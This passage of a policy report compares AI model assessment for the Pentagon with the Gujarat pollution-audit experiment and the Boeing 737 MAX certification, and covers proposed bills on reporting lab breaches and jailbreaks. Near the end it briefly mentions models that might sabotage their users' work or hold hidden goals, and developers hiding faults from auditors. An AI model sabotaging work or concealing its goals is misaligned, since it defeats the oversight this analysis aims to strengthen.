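The House proposal would bar the Pentagon from taking action against someone's contract because of a good-faith report alone. The word "alone" weakens this protection, since officials could still act on the reported fault. But they need that freedom, because a buyer must be able to stop using a dangerous model.

What happened to Anthropic gives suppliers reason to care whether reporting is compulsory. In October the administration's new AI task force put Michael in charge of developing ways for labs to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. These warnings build on an accord that President Trump described only as "morally binding", CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Michael also wrote the memo that called Anthropic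 a growing risk, partly because of its conduct in the press. A company free to stay silent may well hesitate to tell him about an embarrassing failure. Compulsory reporting would help, because a company that reports only what the law requires looks less disloyal than one that volunteers bad news.

Other members of Congress have proposed weaker and stronger measures. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Jackson of Texas offered in June, would have the Pentagon issue security guidance that AI suppliers could ignore. A November bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would go beyond both self-reporting and the president's voluntary system of early access by requiring developers to give the NSA powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency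 would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. The bill would leave less to developers' judgement, but a review before release would not have caught the 2026 break-ins, which happened while the companies were still testing.

The Banks and Gillibrand bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee after its introduction on 29 September. Congress could also enact its main idea through the 2027 defence bill. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described working on a similar reporting duty for the annual defence bill. Negotiators were still trying to agree on the defence bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.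 Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers. If Congress passes neither measure before its term ends in early January 2027, Banks and Gillibrand will have to reintroduce their bill.

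## Evidence on paid assessors: pollution audits in Gujarat and the Boeing 737 MAX

No experiment has randomly assigned assessors to AI models. When METR and Anthropic judge the same model differently, the reason may be METR's independence, its staff or its methods. Case histories from AI also don't settle whether independence improves assessments. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how companies that sell AI hiring tools have used audit results to disguise deeper failures. It also points out that NIST, which sells no face recognition product, failed for years to measure whether the systems it tested made more mistakes with some ethnic groups. Some of those systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

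Better evidence about an assessor's incentives comes from other industries. Raji and colleagues, who study AI audits, draw on a field experiment on outside auditors whom factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid. Six AI companies accepted a similar arrangement when they agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026. The Boeing 737 MAX case is closer to self-assessment, because Boeing's own employees certified much of the aircraft on the government's behalf.

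### Pollution audits that cost less than the measurements

Since 1996, Gujarat's courts have required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The scheme has formal safeguards. Audit teams need a new certificate every two years, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that files false reports can lose its certificate.

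Audit prices suggested that the safeguards weren't working. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and both auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. For 10,000 rupees, an auditor could not have taken all the readings it reported.

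### The experiment with assigned auditors

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever it reported. The fee averaged 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
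- Staff from independent engineering colleges arrived unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect it. These are the results for all pollutants together, calculated from the researchers' estimates:

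| Share of readings | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned, paid from the pool and checked |
|---|---|---|
| Over the legal limit, according to the colleges | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Over the legal limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit (the difference) | 28.8% | 5.4% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 81%. Under the old rules, auditors reported about 35 violations for every 100 that the colleges found, compared with 86 under the new rules. If a plant's own staff had admitted to even half of the violations, they would have told the regulator more than the outside auditors did under the old rules.

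The false readings clustered just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a very low reading. At plants under the old rules, 73% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

The same auditors often reported truthfully under one set of rules and falsely under the other. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that weren't paying them. The improvement therefore can't have come only from more honest firms joining the scheme. At least in this market, the terms a firm worked under were a better guide to its next report than its reputation was.

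The evidence that plants became cleaner is weaker. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and among the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

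The worst polluters probably reacted most because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. Honest audit reports might have changed nothing if the regulator had ignored them.

The researchers introduced the four parts as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution under the new rules jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other, since an assigned auditor on a very low fee would still skip measurements, and a well-paid one whom nobody checked could take a bribe. Because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, the experiment also doesn't show how plants would have reacted to a compulsory charge.

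### How Boeing's employees came to certify Boeing's aircraft

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, including a manufacturer's employees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of how this delegation affected the 737 MAX. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records.

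The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers, who each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a system created in 2005, a manufacturer with enough experience appoints and manages its own representatives. Boeing had about 1,500 of these authorized representatives. They were supposed to act for the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or roughly one engineer for every 60 representatives.

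Boeing managers also acted as intermediaries between the representatives and the FAA's specialists. This spared the agency many routine enquiries but made it harder for a worried engineer to speak to the FAA directly.

The FAA was supposed to delegate routine, low-risk work and stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

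### The software that the FAA misunderstood

The 737 MAX had a new piece of flight-control software called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced how Boeing's staff and the FAA dealt with it:

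- In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Several authorized representatives later knew of this, but none told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it.
- In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system. If they stressed that it was new, they noted, "there may be greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative approved the plan.
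- In December 2015, another representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. Colleagues largely dismissed the question, and it did not reach the FAA.
- In March 2016, Boeing let MCAS operate at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. On the same day, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed.
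- In June 2016, a representative questioned what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments but decided that no requirement had been broken, and again the FAA did not hear of the concern.
- Between November 2016 and January 2017, the FAA handed Boeing the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS and that it had originally kept for itself.

The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a sensor made MCAS repeatedly push down the noses of two airliners. Both crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

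Most of these steps did not require anyone to lie. Some of the representatives asked the right questions, but they asked their colleagues and accepted the answers. The FAA was also at fault. One of its offices knew about the redesign but failed to tell the others. Boeing maintained that it had told the agency about the redesign many times and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests.

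A report by one party's staff deserves some caution, but other sources support its main findings. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that limitations in the process had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. This is more worrying than a broken rule, because a ministry could also follow every step of its procedure for approving an AI model and still misunderstand the model.

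Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the stick. An FAA engineer who had compared the two designs would have had an obvious reason to ask why the 737 MAX lacked these safeguards.

### Pressure on the representatives and on the regulator

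In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of the more than 520 who took part, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, most of them more than once. About 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that 97% understood how to report pressure, but representatives could know how to report it and still not feel safe doing so.

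Only about a third of the representatives answered, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. But even if nobody else felt pressure, those who reported it would make up more than one in eight of all the representatives. The inspector general found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the representatives were "adequately independent" of the company, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

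FAA staff felt pressure too. In a survey of the agency's aviation safety organisation, 56% of respondents from the aircraft certification service believed that outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to going to a knife fight with toy weapons. An investigation by Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. This happened after the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again. A tester can lose some of its independence if the company helps to run the test.

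### The 2020 reform and the case for keeping delegation

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, which would have covered the 10-second test. The FAA must approve the people a company selects as representatives, and the act forbids company supervisors from interfering with their work. Two months later, the inspector general called for further reform, as Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

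Congress kept delegation itself, for understandable reasons. The FAA can't hire enough specialists to check every part of every aircraft, and the people who know a new system best usually work for its manufacturer. Aviation authorities in other countries also delegate. The safety record supports delegation too. From 2010 to 2018, when manufacturers were doing much of the certification, US airlines carried billions of passengers and had one passenger death. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought this record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent, but a system that routinely produced unsafe aircraft could hardly have achieved it.

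Delegation probably worked because most parts of a new airliner resemble parts that engineers already understand. It failed on a new part, after the manufacturer had helped persuade the regulator that the part wasn't new. Frontier models have few parts that anyone understands that well. If a ministry lets developers assess only the routine aspects of a model, it will need its own experts to decide which aspects are routine.

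Aviation also has safeguards that military AI mostly lacks. Detailed standards specify what an engineer must prove, and independent investigators examine every serious accident and publish their findings. Boeing's representatives also had a formal duty to the FAA, though they didn't always act on it. The released parts of the 2025 Pentagon contracts don't give a developer's risk forecasters a similar duty to the department.

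### Where the comparison with military AI breaks down

Gujarat's legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the colleges could check an auditor's reading by returning to measure at the same chimney with the same equipment. Some risks of military AI have an agreed measure but no legal limit. For example, testers know how to calculate the share of vehicles that a targeting aid misses, but no law sets a maximum. Other risks, such as the chance that a model will sabotage its user's work, have neither an agreed measure nor a limit. If a second assessor gives a different estimate of that chance, a ministry can't tell whether the first was biased or the two merely disagreed.

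This makes spot checks harder, though not useless. Suppose a developer tests a model on 30,000 intelligence summaries and its own staff mark them. At ten minutes each, an independent analyst could re-mark a random 600 in 100 hours. If the staff had wrongly passed one summary in 100, the analyst would almost certainly catch at least one mistake. If they had wrongly passed one in 1,000, the chance would be only about 45%. A small check can expose habitual leniency, but it can't establish that a system meets the strictest safety levels.

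A ministry could also check whether results cluster just below the thresholds, the pattern that exposed Gujarat's auditors. A single such result, like the 1.97 that METR calculated for Anthropic against a threshold of 2, means little. If several developers' reports showed results just below their thresholds year after year, it would be reasonable to suspect the assessors.

Assigning auditors at random requires enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Few outside bodies can assess a frontier model in depth, and those that can specialise. METR, for example, doesn't claim expertise in biological weapons. Military secrecy further reduces the number available. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) notes that private auditors may need security clearances even if a public body appoints them, and that the appointment process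 may cause delays. Anyone who checks the auditors' work on a classified system will also need a clearance.

Choosing at random among three cleared assessors would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient. But the assessors and developers would soon all know one another, and an assessor who hoped to work for a developer later would still have a reason to go easy on it. A long ban on taking such jobs would help, but it would make a small profession less attractive to join.

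Assessors also need access to confidential information. Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed outside AI gave auditors some way to get it, such as entering a building or reading the accounts. Assigning an AI assessor at random achieves little if the developer can still refuse access, so the ministry would have to require access in the contract.

### Which reforms carry over

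The Pentagon could adopt the main parts of the Gujarat scheme without a new law by making them conditions of its contracts. It would choose the assessor, pay from a common fund, and have someone else repeat part of the work. The fund could be small. One per cent of the combined $800 million ceiling of the four 2025 agreements would be $8 million, nearly as much as CAISI's annual budget. But the charge would have to be a fixed fee, because a percentage of the money actually committed might raise very little.

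An accuracy bonus would be harder to copy, because it needs a correct answer to compare with the assessor's. It might work for hacking tests and image recognition. For judgements about a model's hidden goals, a bonus for agreeing with a second assessor could lead both assessors to give the conventional answer.

Researchers have proposed several of these changes for AI in general. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests giving early access to outside auditors the developer has not selected. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, the most detailed recent plan, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people moving between auditing and the industry in either direction. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled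 on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They want governments to require audits when buying AI, with particularly strong requirements for uses such as health and defence.

They are more cautious about payment. They call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but none of their eight recommended next steps would create a common fund or assign auditors to companies. Their "auditor of auditors" comes closest to the colleges' unannounced visits, but much would depend on whether it repeated tests or only read reports. Several of the plan's many contributors work for organisations that could sell or carry out these audits, including METR and Apollo Research. These organisations have an interest in a larger market for auditing, but perhaps less interest in a scheme that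 would stop them choosing their clients.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, place the best current practice at the lowest, and say that neither of the top two is feasible yet. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Paying assessors differently could make them more willing to report what they find, but it would not enable them to detect a fault that a developer had hidden well.
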